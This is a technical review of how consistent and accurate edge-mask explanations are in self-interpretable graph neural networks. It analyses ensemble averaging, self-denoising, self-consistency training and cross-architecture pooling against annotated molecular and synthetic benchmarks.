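If every network in an ensemble makes the same error, it doesn't show in the spread of their masks, but researchers can measure it on data where they know the correct edges. Tai and colleagues ran such tests on self-interpretable networks in 2025 and proposed EE as a result. In the group's later results, averaging masks with EE roughly halved the disagreement between explanations. On one set of molecules, it also raised the AUC by seven points, which closed less than half of the gap to a perfect AUC.

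### Four datasets and their right answers

The tests use one artificial dataset and three sets of molecules. The artificial dataset, BA-2MOTIFS, has 1,000 graphs, each with a random base of 20 nodes and a five-node piece attached. The piece is a six-edge house (a square with a triangle on top) in half the graphs and a five-edge ring in the other half. The label is the type of piece, and the correct explanation is the set of edges inside that piece.

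In 3MR, the label indicates whether a molecule contains a three-membered ring, such as the ring of two carbons and an oxygen in an epoxide. The right answer is the ring's three bonds. In BENZENE, the label indicates whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, and the right answer is the six bonds of each ring. MUTAGENICITY contains compounds that laboratories have tested for DNA damage, and the right answer is the bonds of the nitro and amino groups in the mutagenic ones.

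In the first three datasets, the annotated structure defines the label, so no other edge is needed to determine it. In MUTAGENICITY, the label comes from an experiment, and the annotation is based on what chemists know about two groups of atoms. Other structures can also make a compound mutagenic, but a mask that marks one of them gets a lower AUC.

A molecule without a benzene ring has no annotated bonds. The benchmark can therefore test how well a mask shows that a ring is present, but it has no right answer for a mask that explains why a molecule was classified as having no ring.

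### Why different seeds give different masks

*Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows the masks of five independently trained SMGNN networks. The masks vary considerably and often highlight irrelevant structures. The group's 2025 paper identifies the root cause of both the inconsistency and the inaccuracy as redundancy, which it attributes to weak conciseness regularization.

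Redundancy can make networks select different bonds. Suppose the penalty works as a budget, as Tai and colleagues treat it in their paper on self-inconsistency. A molecule has 30 bonds, six of them in a benzene ring, and each network may select 15. Selecting the ring lowers the classification loss, which leaves nine selections for the other 24 bonds. The label does not depend on those bonds, so no set of nine lowers the loss more than another, and the choice depends on the seed. If two networks pick their nine at random, they differ on 2 × 9 × 15/24 = 11.25 bonds on average, although both have selected the whole ring.

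With s spare selections, the average difference is 2s(1 − s/24). This is zero when s is 0, and also when s is 24, because two networks that select everything make identical selections. Redundancy therefore produces inconsistency only when it is partial. Papernotes' *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, a summary of the 2026 paper, reports an extreme case from MUTAGENICITY, where GAT networks with an additional training term but no conciseness penalty had an SHD of only 0.04. Their masks covered almost the whole molecule, and their AUC was 81.8%.

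There are two obstacles to fixing this with a stronger penalty. The first is that graphs differ in the share of bonds an explanation needs, while the penalty has a single weight β for the entire dataset. A benzene ring makes up half of a molecule with 12 bonds and a fifth of one with 30. A limit of half the bonds would allow nine more than needed in the larger molecule, while a limit of a fifth would leave room for only two of the ring's six bonds in the smaller one.

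This picture is simplified, because SMGNN penalizes importance scores rather than capping their total. In principle, any penalty weight above zero should push an unneeded edge's score to zero, but in practice it does not. With a GIN backbone on BENZENE, SMGNN's average edge score was still 46.7%.

The other obstacle is that researchers usually choose β by validation accuracy. Tai and colleagues varied β for SMGNN on BA-2MOTIFS and found that accuracy stayed at about 95–97% under the weaker penalties, then fell to about 93% at β = 0.5 and 81% at β = 1. Choosing by accuracy would exclude the strongest penalties but hardly distinguish between the weaker ones, even if some gave much cleaner masks.

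A weak penalty is sometimes the right choice. For GSAT on BA-2MOTIFS, the same researchers lowered β from 1, the value they used in 2025, to 0.05. They report that this raised validation accuracy and gave consistently better results.

Their experiments also test the penalty fairly directly, because in their implementation GAT and SMGNN have the same training loss except that SMGNN's includes a penalty on the total score. With a GIN backbone on MUTAGENICITY, the average edge score was 20.5% for SMGNN and 88.7% for GAT. SMGNN's average AUC was 98.1%, compared with 91.7% for GAT, and its standard deviation across seeds was 0.4 points, compared with 6.0. These results are what we would expect if redundancy were the problem. The results on BENZENE are less clear. The table gives the average AUC of single networks on BENZENE, with the average edge score in brackets, both in per cent.

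| Framework | GIN | GraphSAGE | GatedGCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 83.5 (64) | 92.1 (46) | 90.4 (37) |
| CAL | 77.6 (61) | 91.2 (34) | 90.7 (34) |
| SMGNN | 84.4 (47) | 91.0 (28) | 88.9 (25) |
| GSAT | 90.7 (57) | 92.7 (55) | 92.7 (58) |

The differences between backbones fit the redundancy account. GAT, CAL and SMGNN all gave much higher scores and much lower AUC with GIN than with the other two backbones. GSAT's average score and AUC changed little.

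The account fits the results less well within a single backbone. SMGNN's penalty lowered the average score in all three columns, but the AUC rose by less than a point with GIN and fell by one to one and a half points with GraphSAGE and GatedGCN. Classification accuracy also fell by more than five points with those two backbones. The penalty was apparently too weak for the GIN networks and already too strong for some of the others, which supports the claim that tuning cannot easily remove redundancy. But the results also show that a more concise mask is not necessarily more accurate, so they do not justify the term "root cause".

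### How EE combines the masks

EE relies on redundant scores falling on different edges in different networks, rather than trying to remove them from any single network.

1. Train several networks with the same framework, backbone and data, each from a different random seed.
2. Run each network on the graph and keep its edge mask.
3. For each edge, take the mean of the networks' scores.
4. Use the mean mask as the explanation.

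Suppose five networks score a bond outside the benzene ring 0.8, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.7, and all five score a ring bond near 0.9. The mean scores are 0.42 and about 0.9, so with a threshold of 0.5, the mean mask includes the ring bond and leaves out the outside bond. Individually, only the first and fifth networks would select the outside bond, so six of the ten pairs of networks disagree about it.

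Averaging would not change the AUC in this example because every network already ranks the two bonds correctly. Even the first network scores the outside bond at 0.8, below the ring bond's 0.9. Averaging improves the AUC only when some network scores an outside bond at least as high as a ring bond. If the first network had scored the outside bond at 0.95, it would have ranked the pair wrongly, and averaging would have corrected the ranking by lowering that score to 0.45. EE can therefore make explanations much more consistent without making them more plausible.

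The molecule with 30 bonds shows how much EE could achieve under ideal conditions. Each network gives a score of 1 to the ring and to nine other bonds picked at random. If we count ties as half, a single mask has an average AUC of about 81%. In the mean of five masks, an outside bond ties with the ring only if all five networks picked it, and the probability of that is 0.7%. The average AUC is then 99.6%. Real networks would fall short of this to the extent that they tend to pick the same wrong bonds.

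### What pooling gained

The figures below, from Papernotes, compare single networks with EE ensembles. The GSAT networks were fine-tuned for self-consistency beforehand, so their rows show what EE added to masks that were already fairly stable.

| Networks | Dataset | AUC, single (%) | AUC, EE (%) | SHD, single | SHD, EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN | BA-2MOTIFS | 99.32 | 99.59 | 10.44 | 4.99 |
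| SMGNN | BENZENE | 84.38 | 91.38 | 16.06 | 8.55 |
| GSAT, fine-tuned | BA-2MOTIFS | 99.30 | 99.35 | 2.73 | 1.19 |
| GSAT, fine-tuned | BENZENE | 92.80 | 93.53 | 2.32 | 1.14 |

The SHD fell by about half in every row, including SMGNN on MUTAGENICITY, where it fell from 12.65 to 6.21. The gains in AUC varied much more, and only SMGNN on BENZENE improved substantially, by 7.0 points. Its AUC had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across seeds, so the gain is too large to be due to a few networks that happened to be good.

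That gain closes 45% of the gap between 84.38% and a perfect score. In the idealised molecule, which started from a similar AUC, averaging closed 98% of the gap, so the spare scores of real SMGNN networks can't be as independent as the idealised case assumes. For squared error, averaging five networks removes four fifths of the error that averaging any number could remove. The formula behind that figure does not hold for AUC, but it makes shared error a likely cause of much of the remaining gap, and more seeds would not correct shared error.

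On BA-2MOTIFS, SMGNN gained only 0.27 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.36 between seeds. There was little to gain, since all four frameworks average between 98.6% and 99.7% on this dataset with a GIN or GraphSAGE backbone. On 3MR they average between 98.4% and 99.4% with GraphSAGE. On MUTAGENICITY every framework reaches at least 97% with GraphSAGE or GatedGCN, although GAT with GIN leaves more room for improvement. Averaging results over the four datasets would therefore make pooling look less useful for plausibility than it is where single networks do badly. It would also hide how few settings leave enough room for improvement to test pooling.

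Switching the backbone or the framework also improves the mask on BENZENE, by nearly as much as pooling does. Five SMGNN networks with a GIN backbone reach 91.4% when pooled, while a single SMGNN network with GraphSAGE averages 91.0% and a single GSAT network with GIN averages 90.7%.

It is hard to know which switch to make. GAT's accuracy on BENZENE was 91.6% with GIN and 90.2% with GatedGCN, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked GIN. However, its AUC was 83.5% with GIN and 90.4% with GatedGCN. Researchers can't see this difference without annotated edges, but they can still apply EE to whatever networks they have, which is a better argument for EE than the size of the gain.

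Tai and colleagues also measured how accurately the networks classified graphs from the explanations. With GIN on BA-2MOTIFS, average accuracy was 95.5% for single SMGNN networks and 100% for SMGNN with EE. For CAL, the averages were 91.9% and 98.1%. Pooling may not account for all of the improvement, because the procedure, which they reused from their 2025 paper, includes training the classifier for ten more epochs while the rest of the network stays frozen.

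An ensemble of five networks takes about 400% more computation than a single network, because the user has to train four more networks and pass every new graph through all five to explain it. Self-denoising, which compares two passes through one network, adds only 4–6%. In *Consensus-Driven Distillation for Trustworthy Explanations in Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhou and colleagues say that the computation needed to run the ensemble limits its use, and they train a single network to reproduce the ensemble's consensus instead.

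### How the ensembles overlap

The fall in SHD probably overstates how well two separately trained ensembles would agree. Tai and colleagues trained ten networks for each setting and put five in each ensemble, so any third ensemble has to reuse networks from the first two.

The published accuracies indicate that more than two ensembles were tested, so some of them must have shared members. On BA-2MOTIFS, every single-network average is a multiple of 0.1%, as expected with ten networks and 100 test graphs. Two ensembles tested on 100 graphs would give a multiple of 0.5%, but the average for CAL with EE and a GIN backbone is 98.05%. The 2025 code of Tai and colleagues also has an option called "test_by_sample_ensemble", which suggests that the program draws ensembles at random from the trained networks.

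There are 252 ways to choose five networks from ten, and two random choices have 2.5 networks in common on average. To see what this does to consistency, suppose the networks' scores for an edge vary independently with variance σ². The expected squared difference between the mean scores of two ensembles that share k of their five members is

2(5 − k)σ²/25.

The expected squared difference is 2σ² for two single networks, 0.4σ² for two separate ensembles, and 0.2σ² for two ensembles that share 2.5 members on average. The shared networks alone would therefore halve the disagreement that remains after pooling. SHD counts selected edges, not squared differences, so its values need not fall by the same factor, but the overlap still makes them too low. If two laboratories each trained their own five networks, their pooled explanations would differ by more than the table shows.

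The overlap between ensembles does not bias the average AUC, because each ensemble is still an ordinary set of five networks. But however many ensembles are drawn, they all come from the same ten networks, so the standard deviation across them understates how much the average AUC would change with ten new networks.

Each of these ensembles uses a single backbone. In 2026 Tai and colleagues ran the test with GIN, then repeated it with GraphSAGE and GatedGCN. The repetition is evidence that EE does not depend on one architecture, but it does not show whether pooling different architectures would remove errors that five GIN networks share. BENZENE would be a good dataset for testing this, because GIN networks score much lower on it than the other backbones do, and pooling them raised the score by seven points but still left it short of perfect.

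### Whether the networks use the annotated edges

These AUC figures compare masks with annotations, but a network may reach the right label without using the annotated edges. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer warned about this in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). On BA-2MOTIFS, for example, a network could detect only the house and output "ring" whenever it finds no house. The ring's edges would play no part in that decision, so a faithful mask would leave them unmarked and have a poor AUC.

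A related problem arises when a graph contains more than one sufficient reason for its label. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes what Faber and colleagues call the redundant evidence pitfall. If several explanations are correct and the benchmark accepts only one of them, a correct mask can get a bad score. (This has nothing to do with redundancy in the sense of spare importance, since here each piece of evidence really does determine the label.)

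Redundant evidence can also distort the comparison between single networks and ensembles. Suppose a molecule has two benzene rings, with all twelve bonds annotated, and each network relies on only one ring. A perfectly faithful mask scores that ring's bonds 1 and all other bonds 0, so its AUC is 75%. If three of five networks rely on the first ring and two on the second, the mean mask scores the rings' bonds 0.6 and 0.4 and all other bonds 0, which gives an AUC of 100%. The mean mask better identifies the bonds that make the molecule positive, but it describes none of the five networks, because each ignores one of the rings. A rise in AUC from pooling is therefore evidence about the task, and can occur even when the explanation becomes less faithful to every network.

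Tai and colleagues accept that AUC is only as good as the annotations, but reply that all four datasets have been independently checked and that the annotations match how self-interpretable networks decide. They cite their own 2025 paper for this, so the check is not independent of the group that proposed EE. Checking a dataset also cannot cover every network later trained on it, since the seed alone may determine which of two rings a network relies on.

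The accuracy figures on BENZENE are another reason for caution. A benzene ring completely determines the label, so a network that had learned this rule would make no mistakes. GSAT, the most accurate framework on this dataset with a GraphSAGE backbone, averaged 93.6%. The networks must therefore have learned something that usually accompanies a benzene ring but is not the ring itself. On 3MR, GSAT with GraphSAGE averaged 99.6%, so there is less room for such a difference.

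The way these networks compute edge scores makes this plausible. The GIN networks score each bond from the vectors of its two atoms after two rounds of message passing. In a six-membered ring, two rounds are too few for those vectors to depend on the bond on the opposite side. If the atoms' initial vectors record only their elements, a ring bond would get exactly the same score if the opposite bond were removed, leaving an open chain. A high score therefore reflects a local arrangement of atoms that is typical of benzene but does not require a closed ring. The prediction can use somewhat more of the molecule, because the encoder runs again on the scored graph. But the mask gets full credit for the ring bond whether or not the network has detected a ring.

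## Re-explanation tests: noise that agreement between models misses

Testing each network in an ensemble against itself can sometimes expose errors that the networks share, which comparing them with each other cannot do. A self-interpretable network given its own explanation as input often produces a different explanation, and the edges whose scores change are mostly unnecessary for the task.

### Explaining the explanation

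The test runs one network twice. The first pass takes the whole graph G and produces the mask M⁽¹⁾. The second takes the graph weighted by that mask, G ⊙ M⁽¹⁾, and produces M⁽²⁾. Tai and colleagues, in their work on self-inconsistency, compare the two masks edge by edge, for example by the mean absolute difference in score. The comparison requires no annotated edges or second network.

Tai and colleagues plotted each edge's second score against its first on BA-2MOTIFS. In all four frameworks, the edges of the house or ring stayed close to the diagonal, where the two scores are equal, and most large deviations occurred in a subset of the other edges. Their project page for *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* shows that deviations were also concentrated on unimportant edges for SMGNN and GSAT across all four benchmark datasets.

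### Why some scores change

The network's weights are the same in both passes, so any change must come from the input. Suppose a carbon atom has three neighbours, and the same entry of each neighbour's vector is 1. In the first pass, a GIN layer adds these entries to get 3. If the mask gives the atom's bonds scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the sum in the second pass is 2. This changes the atom's vector, which can change the score of every bond that touches the atom, because the network computes a bond's score from the vectors of the two atoms it joins.

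This explains why scores can change but not why the important ones mostly don't. Tai and colleagues propose that a network assigns hidden signals to some edges, which divides the edges into three groups:

- Edges with a positive signal get a high score and keep it when their surroundings change.
- Edges with a negative signal get a low score and keep it too.
- Context-driven edges have no signal, so their scores depend mainly on the messages that reach their end nodes, and can fall anywhere from 0 to 1.

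Tai and colleagues expect important edges to have positive signals, while unimportant edges may belong to any group. Under a weak conciseness penalty, some unimportant edges keep positive signals and many are context-driven. A stronger penalty moves more unimportant edges to the negative group. If the penalty is too strong, even important edges lose their signals, and predictions get worse.

A proposition about budgets is meant to support this account. Let K be the total score a network may hand out, let |Eₚ|, |Eₙ| and |E_c| be the numbers of positive, negative and context-driven edges, and let μₚ, μₙ and μ_c be their average scores. The total stays within K with probability at least q if

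K ≥ |Eₚ|μₚ + |Eₙ|μₙ + |E_c|c_q, where c_q = μ_c + ½√(q/(1 − q)).

The proof is valid, but the bound is very loose. For q = 0.9, c_q is μ_c + 1.5, although no edge can score more than 1. Reserving a score of 1 for every context-driven edge would keep the total within K with certainty, so the formula is useless for any q of 0.8 or more. The looseness also affects the argument about signals, because making a positive edge context-driven lowers the required budget only if c_q is below μₚ. If μₚ is 0.9 and μ_c is 0.4, that is true only for q below 0.5. Support for the hypothesis therefore has to come from experiments.

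The main experiment used SMGNN on BA-2MOTIFS. For each edge, Tai and colleagues computed how much its score changed between the two masks and how much its neighbours' scores changed on average, then correlated the two under penalties of different strengths. Under weak penalties, the correlation was higher for unimportant edges, and the important edges were largely stable. As β rose, the correlation for important edges rose too, and at β = 1 it could exceed that for unimportant edges. Accuracy fell under the strongest penalties, to 81% at β = 1. As the hypothesis implies, even the important edges became sensitive to their surroundings at about the point where the network could no longer predict well.

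The experiment does not measure the change in surroundings directly, which weakens the correlation as evidence. A neighbouring edge that scores 0.1 in both masks counts as unchanged, although masking has cut the weight of its messages from 1 to 0.1. Two edges that meet at a node also share that node's vector, so their scores would tend to move together even without hidden signals.

A simpler explanation for the stability of the important edges is that their surroundings hardly change. Most neighbours of an edge in the house are other house edges. If these all score 0.95, a sum of three messages falls only from 3 to 2.85. Around an edge in the random base, where the neighbours might score 0.3, the same sum falls from 3 to 0.9. The house edge would then keep its score even if that score depended entirely on context. Tai and colleagues suggest that the signals may come from features of an edge's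 end nodes, but every node in BA-2MOTIFS starts with the same features, so the networks can distinguish house edges from the rest only through messages. Weakening the other house edges by hand would help separate the two explanations, because an edge should then keep its score only if it has a signal of its own.

The practical use of self-inconsistency does not depend on which explanation is right. It requires only that unneeded edges change more than needed ones.

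### Lowering the scores that change

Self-denoising reduces an edge's score in proportion to its instability. If m is the edge's score in the first mask and Δs is the absolute difference between its two scores, the new score is

m̃ = max(0, (1 − ηΔs)m),

where η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose an important edge scores 0.80 with a Δs of 0.02, and a spurious edge scores 0.85 with a Δs of 0.30. The first mask ranks them in the wrong order. They swap places once η exceeds

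(0.85 − 0.80) / (0.85 × 0.30 − 0.80 × 0.02) = 0.05/0.239 ≈ 0.21.

At η = 0.5, the important edge scores 0.79 and the spurious one 0.72.

The correction can also push an important edge down the ranking. Suppose the important edge were the unstable one, with a score of 0.80 and a Δs of 0.30, and a spurious edge scored 0.75 in both passes. With η = 0.5, the important edge would drop to 0.68 and rank second. Because Δs is an absolute difference, the formula also lowers the score of an edge whose score rises in the second pass. It does not lower the score of a spurious edge if the network scores that edge the same both times.

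A large η can also disturb the prediction, since the classifier learned from uncorrected masks. Tai and colleagues prove that, if the network draws edges at random according to their scores, the expected change in a predicted probability is at most η times the sum of mΔs over all edges. But ten edges, each with a score of 0.5 and a Δs of 0.2, bring that sum to 1, so at η = 0.5 the bound allows the probability to shift by 0.5. In practice, they briefly retrain the classifier on the corrected masks and choose the η that gives the best validation accuracy, though they found that 0.5 or 1 usually works well without tuning.

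With a GIN backbone, self-denoising raised the average AUC in all 16 combinations of framework and dataset and required little extra computation. The gains ranged from 0.07 percentage points for CAL on BA-2MOTIFS to 3.9 for GAT on BENZENE. The table shows the gains on BENZENE.

| Framework | GIN | GraphSAGE | GatedGCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| CAL | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| SMGNN | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
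| GSAT | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

GAT and SMGNN gained most with GIN, where their original masks were poor. CAL's masks with GIN were even worse but gained only 1.5 points, apparently because the second pass reproduces many of their errors.

The improvement did not hold in every case on the other backbones. For GSAT on BA-2MOTIFS, the AUC fell from 99.10% to 99.06% with GraphSAGE and from 98.49% to 98.47% with GatedGCN. These drops are much smaller than the variation between seeds, which was more than a point in both cases, so they show a lack of benefit more than harm. Fidelity sometimes worsened more clearly, especially for CAL. Tai and colleagues attribute CAL's decline to its use of the full graph for prediction.

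They also report that accuracy rose by up to 8 points, but that figure includes the effect of retraining the classifier. For SMGNN with GIN on BA-2MOTIFS, accuracy was 95.5% both before and after self-denoising, and reached 100% only after the classifier was retrained. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from self-denoising without a comparison that gives the classifier the same extra training on uncorrected masks.

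Results from a second group suggest that the effect is not limited to these four datasets. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, fed GSAT's masks back into it and multiplied each new mask by the previous one. They tested this on Spurious-Motif, an artificial benchmark whose training data encourages networks to learn the wrong structure. Each graph joins one of three motifs to one of three kinds of base, and the motif alone determines the label. In the training data, each motif appears with a matching base in 50%, 70% or 90% of cases. In the test data, the base is unrelated to the label.

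With a GIN backbone, the average AUC over four runs rose from 78.5% to 80.3% at the weakest spurious correlation, from 74.1% to 79.7% at the middle one and from 72.0% to 80.5% at the strongest. The scores of unimportant edges fell quickly with each pass, while most important edges kept high scores. A small fraction of the weakly important edges also lost their scores. On two molecule datasets without strong spurious correlations, MolBACE and MolBBBP, the method lowered classification scores with GIN by more than five points.

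When Cai and colleagues replaced the old mask with the new one instead of multiplying the two, AUC and accuracy stayed flat or gradually declined. The improvement therefore came from combining the masks, since the second was not a better explanation than the first. An edge keeps a high product only if it scores well in every pass, so the method is a small ensemble of explanations from one network.

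### Denoising before pooling

EE averages masks across seeds, while self-denoising uses a different comparison, so Tai and colleagues tested whether the two remove the same errors. They corrected each network's mask by self-denoising, then averaged the corrected masks. They report that this consistently gave better results than EE alone. For example, the AUC for GAT with GatedGCN on BA-2MOTIFS rose from 99.53% to 99.64%, closing nearly a quarter of the remaining gap to 100%. For GAT with GraphSAGE on the same data, however, accuracy fell slightly, from 99.90% with EE alone to 99.88% with both.

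The gain in AUC shows that some wrong rankings survive EE, because no further correction could have raised the AUC if averaging had already put every important edge above every unimportant one. Suppose that all five networks score a spurious edge 0.85 and an important edge 0.80. The networks agree perfectly, so EE keeps the wrong order. But if the spurious edge's score shifts by 0.30 in every network's second pass, and the important edge's by only 0.02, self-denoising with η = 0.5 corrects the order in each mask before averaging. This reduces the shared bias b in the averaging formula, which adding more networks cannot do.

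The experiment does not prove that the networks shared all the noise that self-denoising removed. An ensemble of five still contains some random error that a larger one would average out, and self-denoising may reduce that too. Suppose one network scores an unneeded edge 0.9 with a Δs of 0.6, while four others score it 0.3 with no change. The plain mean is 0.42. With η = 1, the first score falls to 0.36 and the mean to 0.31, but the noise removed came from one outlier and was not shared. Repeating the comparison with increasingly large ensembles would help to distinguish shared error from leftover random error, since only an advantage due to shared error should persist as the ensembles grow.

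### Training a network to repeat its explanation

Self-consistency training uses the same signal to change the network. In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai and colleagues first train a network in the usual way, then freeze its encoder and fine-tune the explainer and classifier with an added penalty on the difference between the first and second masks. The fine-tuned network explains a graph in a single pass.

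They justify the penalty by linking self-consistency to faithfulness. If an explanation contains what the network needs, they argue, the network should produce the same explanation when given only that explanation as input. But the mask can change even when the prediction doesn't. GSAT with GIN has a perfect FID on BA-2MOTIFS, so its predicted class never changed in the test, yet self-denoising altered its AUC, so some of its scores must have changed. Self-consistency doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, because a network that gave every edge a score of 1 would repeat its explanation perfectly without showing which edges matter.

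Cai and colleagues use a similar penalty and support it with a theorem that, for a sufficiently flexible network, at least one of the best possible sequences of masks uses the same mask in every pass. Requiring consistency therefore need not rule out the best explanation. But the theorem does not show that a consistent mask is likely to be good, and many bad masks are also consistent.

The training works by moving scores to levels that the second pass reproduces. According to Papernotes, the paper calls a score a near-fixed point if the second pass returns it to within a small tolerance ε. The explainer computes each score by passing a number through the sigmoid function, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. For the second pass to return a score of a to within ε, that number has to fall in a range about 2ε/(a(1 − a)) wide. For ε = 0.01, the range is 0.08 wide at a score of 0.5 and about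 0.4 wide at 0.95. Scores near 0 or 1 are therefore much easier to reproduce than scores in the middle.

Consistency does not determine whether an edge's score rises or falls. The classification loss pushes the scores of important edges towards 1, but a separate conciseness penalty is needed to lower the others. GAT has no such penalty, so self-consistency training on MUTAGENICITY drove its scores almost uniformly to 1. Adding a penalty on the total score raised the AUC from 81.8% to 98.3%. That penalty turns GAT into SMGNN, so the published results for the two after self-consistency training are identical.

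On BA-2MOTIFS, self-consistency training reduced the difference between SMGNN's two masks from 16.87% to 1.84%. It also made separately trained networks agree more with each other, according to figures from Papernotes.

| SMGNN networks with GIN | BA-2MOTIFS, AUC (%) | BA-2MOTIFS, SHD | BENZENE, AUC (%) | BENZENE, SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 99.32 | 10.44 | 84.38 | 16.06 |
| EE | 99.59 | 4.99 | 91.38 | 8.55 |
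| Self-consistency training | 99.87 | 3.48 | 90.07 | 7.19 |
| Self-consistency training and EE | 99.90 | 1.52 | 92.20 | 4.14 |

The training cut the disagreement between networks by more than half on both datasets, even though it never compares one network with another. Many of the edges that one network scores differently in its two passes must therefore also be edges that networks with different seeds score differently, which fits the redundancy account.

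On BENZENE, EE produced more plausible masks than self-consistency training, with an AUC 1.3 points higher, even though the self-consistent networks agreed with each other more closely. EE ensembles can share members, so the SHD for EE is probably too low and the true difference in agreement may be larger. On BA-2MOTIFS, self-consistency training was better on both measures. It is also about five times faster than EE, according to Papernotes.

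Combining EE with self-consistency training gave the best result in every column, which again shows that neither removes all the noise. But their effects overlap. On BENZENE, EE alone left 55% of the single network's gap to a perfect AUC, and self-consistency training alone left 64%. If each removed its usual share of whatever the other left, the combination would leave about 35% of the gap and reach an AUC of 94.5%. It actually left 50% and reached 92.2%. This comparison is rough, since AUC need not improve proportionally, but it suggests that instability within a network and disagreement between networks are far from independent.

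Self-denoising is a reasonable alternative to fine-tuning for a user whose network is already trained. It raised SMGNN's AUC on BENZENE to 88.1%, less than self-consistency training did, but gave the higher AUC for SMGNN on 3MR and MUTAGENICITY and for GSAT on 3MR. Self-consistency training did better in four other cases. The two methods' results for GSAT on BA-2MOTIFS are not directly comparable, because the self-denoising experiment started from networks with a different penalty weight and a higher AUC.

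Tai and colleagues acknowledge that their signal hypothesis does not prove what causes self-inconsistency. They infer the three groups of edges from how scores behave under re-explanation, and cannot identify the groups from the network's parameters. They also say that self-inconsistency and cross-model inconsistency are both incomplete signals, and that using both does not guarantee trustworthy explanations.

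## Pooling experiments with post-hoc explainers

EE pools the built-in masks of networks that share an architecture. A post-hoc explainer can score the edges for any trained network, so researchers can also combine explanations from different architectures. In theory, this helps when the architectures make different errors. However, there is little evidence on graphs, and most of the evidence below comes from images and financial data.

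### Three architectures for detecting malware

Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Attention-Guided Stacked Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection*, combined three architectures that classify Windows programs as benign or malicious. They represent each program as a control flow graph, where a node is a block of instructions that always run one after another and an edge is a possible jump from one block to the next. These graphs are far larger than molecules, averaging about 9,000 nodes for the benign programs and 14,000 and 63,000 for the two collections of malware.

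The three networks, or base learners, are a GCN, a GIN and a GAT. The GAT, in which each node weights its neighbours' messages by learned attention, serves here only as a backbone. A fourth network, the meta-learner, learns to combine the three predictions. To train it, the researchers split the training programs into five parts, trained each architecture on four and had it predict the fifth, so that the meta-learner learned from predictions on programs the base learners had not seen. They then retrained the base learners on all the training programs.

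For each program, the meta-learner computes a score from network i's two predicted probabilities yᵢ and turns the three scores into weights that add up to one:

sᵢ = wᵢ·yᵢ + bᵢ, αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

It then multiplies each network's probabilities by that network's weight and passes the results through a small multilayer network, which outputs the label.

The explanation reuses these weights. A post-hoc explainer scores every edge for each of the three networks. The method divides each network's scores by their total, so that they sum to 1, and then adds up each edge's three normalised scores, weighted by α. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One edge has normalised scores of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.01, and another has 0.02, 0.04 and 0.04. The fused scores are 0.034 and 0.028, so the first edge ranks higher, although two of the three networks score the second edge higher. An edge can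 therefore reach the top because of a single network with a large weight, even though Shokouhinejad and colleagues describe the fused explanation as showing what the ensemble consistently emphasises.

The weights may also not reflect how much each network contributes to the decision. They apply to the inputs of the multilayer network, which has weights of its own. If its weights on the GCN's probabilities are close to zero, the GCN will have little direct effect on the label even with an α of 0.6, but the GCN's edge scores will still dominate the explanation.

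Dividing by the total also causes problems when an explainer, such as integrated gradients, can return negative scores. Scores of 3, −2 and −0.9 add up to 0.1, so division turns them into 30, −20 and −9, which outweigh the other networks' scores. A negative total would flip every sign. Taking absolute values first, or dividing by the sum of the absolute scores, avoids both problems.

The accuracy results give limited support to mixing architectures. The published rates imply a test set of 166 programs. GAT, the best single network, classified 139 of them correctly (83.7%), and the stacked ensemble classified 143 (86.1%). A plain average of the three networks' probabilities reached 82.9%. Shokouhinejad and colleagues write that averaging slightly improves on the individual networks, but by their figures it beat only GIN. The rates for the average fit a test set of 164 programs, two fewer than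 for the other models. Even if the average had classified both missing programs correctly, it would only have tied with the GCN.

The researchers tested the explanations with integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which traces the gradient back through the network and discards negative signals. They measured FID and how often removing the explanation changed the predicted class. With both explainers, the fused explanation had a lower FID than the single networks' explanations, whatever the size of the selected subgraph. The fused and single-network explanations did about equally well on the removal test.

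These comparisons change the predictor along with the explanation, because each explanation was tested on its own model. The stacked model is also more robust. When the researchers added 30% fake edges to the graphs, its accuracy fell by 2.1 points, compared with 3.3 for GAT, 4.0 for GCN and 4.5 for GIN. A predictor that rarely changes its output can have a low FID even with a mediocre mask. This is unlikely to fully explain the stacked model's low FID, since such a predictor should also do worse on the removal test, and the stacked model did not. Running the fused mask and the single networks' masks through the same stacked model would settle the question.

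Neither test could show whether the marked jumps are what makes a program malicious, because the data include no annotated edges and the benign programs come from a different collection than the malware. All three architectures could have learned some other difference between the collections, such as a compiler that is more common in one of them, and a faithful explanation would then mark the jumps that reflect that difference.

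### A committee of image classifiers

The largest test of pooling across architectures used image classifiers, so its results are only suggestive for graphs. In *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) assembled one committee of 81 networks trained on ImageNet and another of 85 networks fine-tuned on CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photographs in which annotators traced each bird's outline.

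They explained each network with LIME and SmoothGrad. LIME divides the image into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It hides random selections of them, records the network's output each time, fits a linear model to the results and uses the coefficients as the superpixels' scores. SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each and averages the gradients of the output with respect to the pixels.

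The committee's "voting" is a form of averaging. For SmoothGrad, Li and colleagues rescale each network's scores to between 0 and 1 and take the mean. For LIME, network i contributes Lᵢₖ²/‖Lᵢ‖ to superpixel k, where Lᵢₖ is its score for that superpixel and ‖Lᵢ‖ is the Euclidean norm of all its scores. Squaring removes the sign. If a network gives two superpixels scores of 0.6 and −0.8, it contributes 0.36 and 0.64, so the superpixel that counts against the predicted class receives more weight. The LIME consensus therefore shows which regions affect the networks' predictions, but not whether they count for or against the predicted class.

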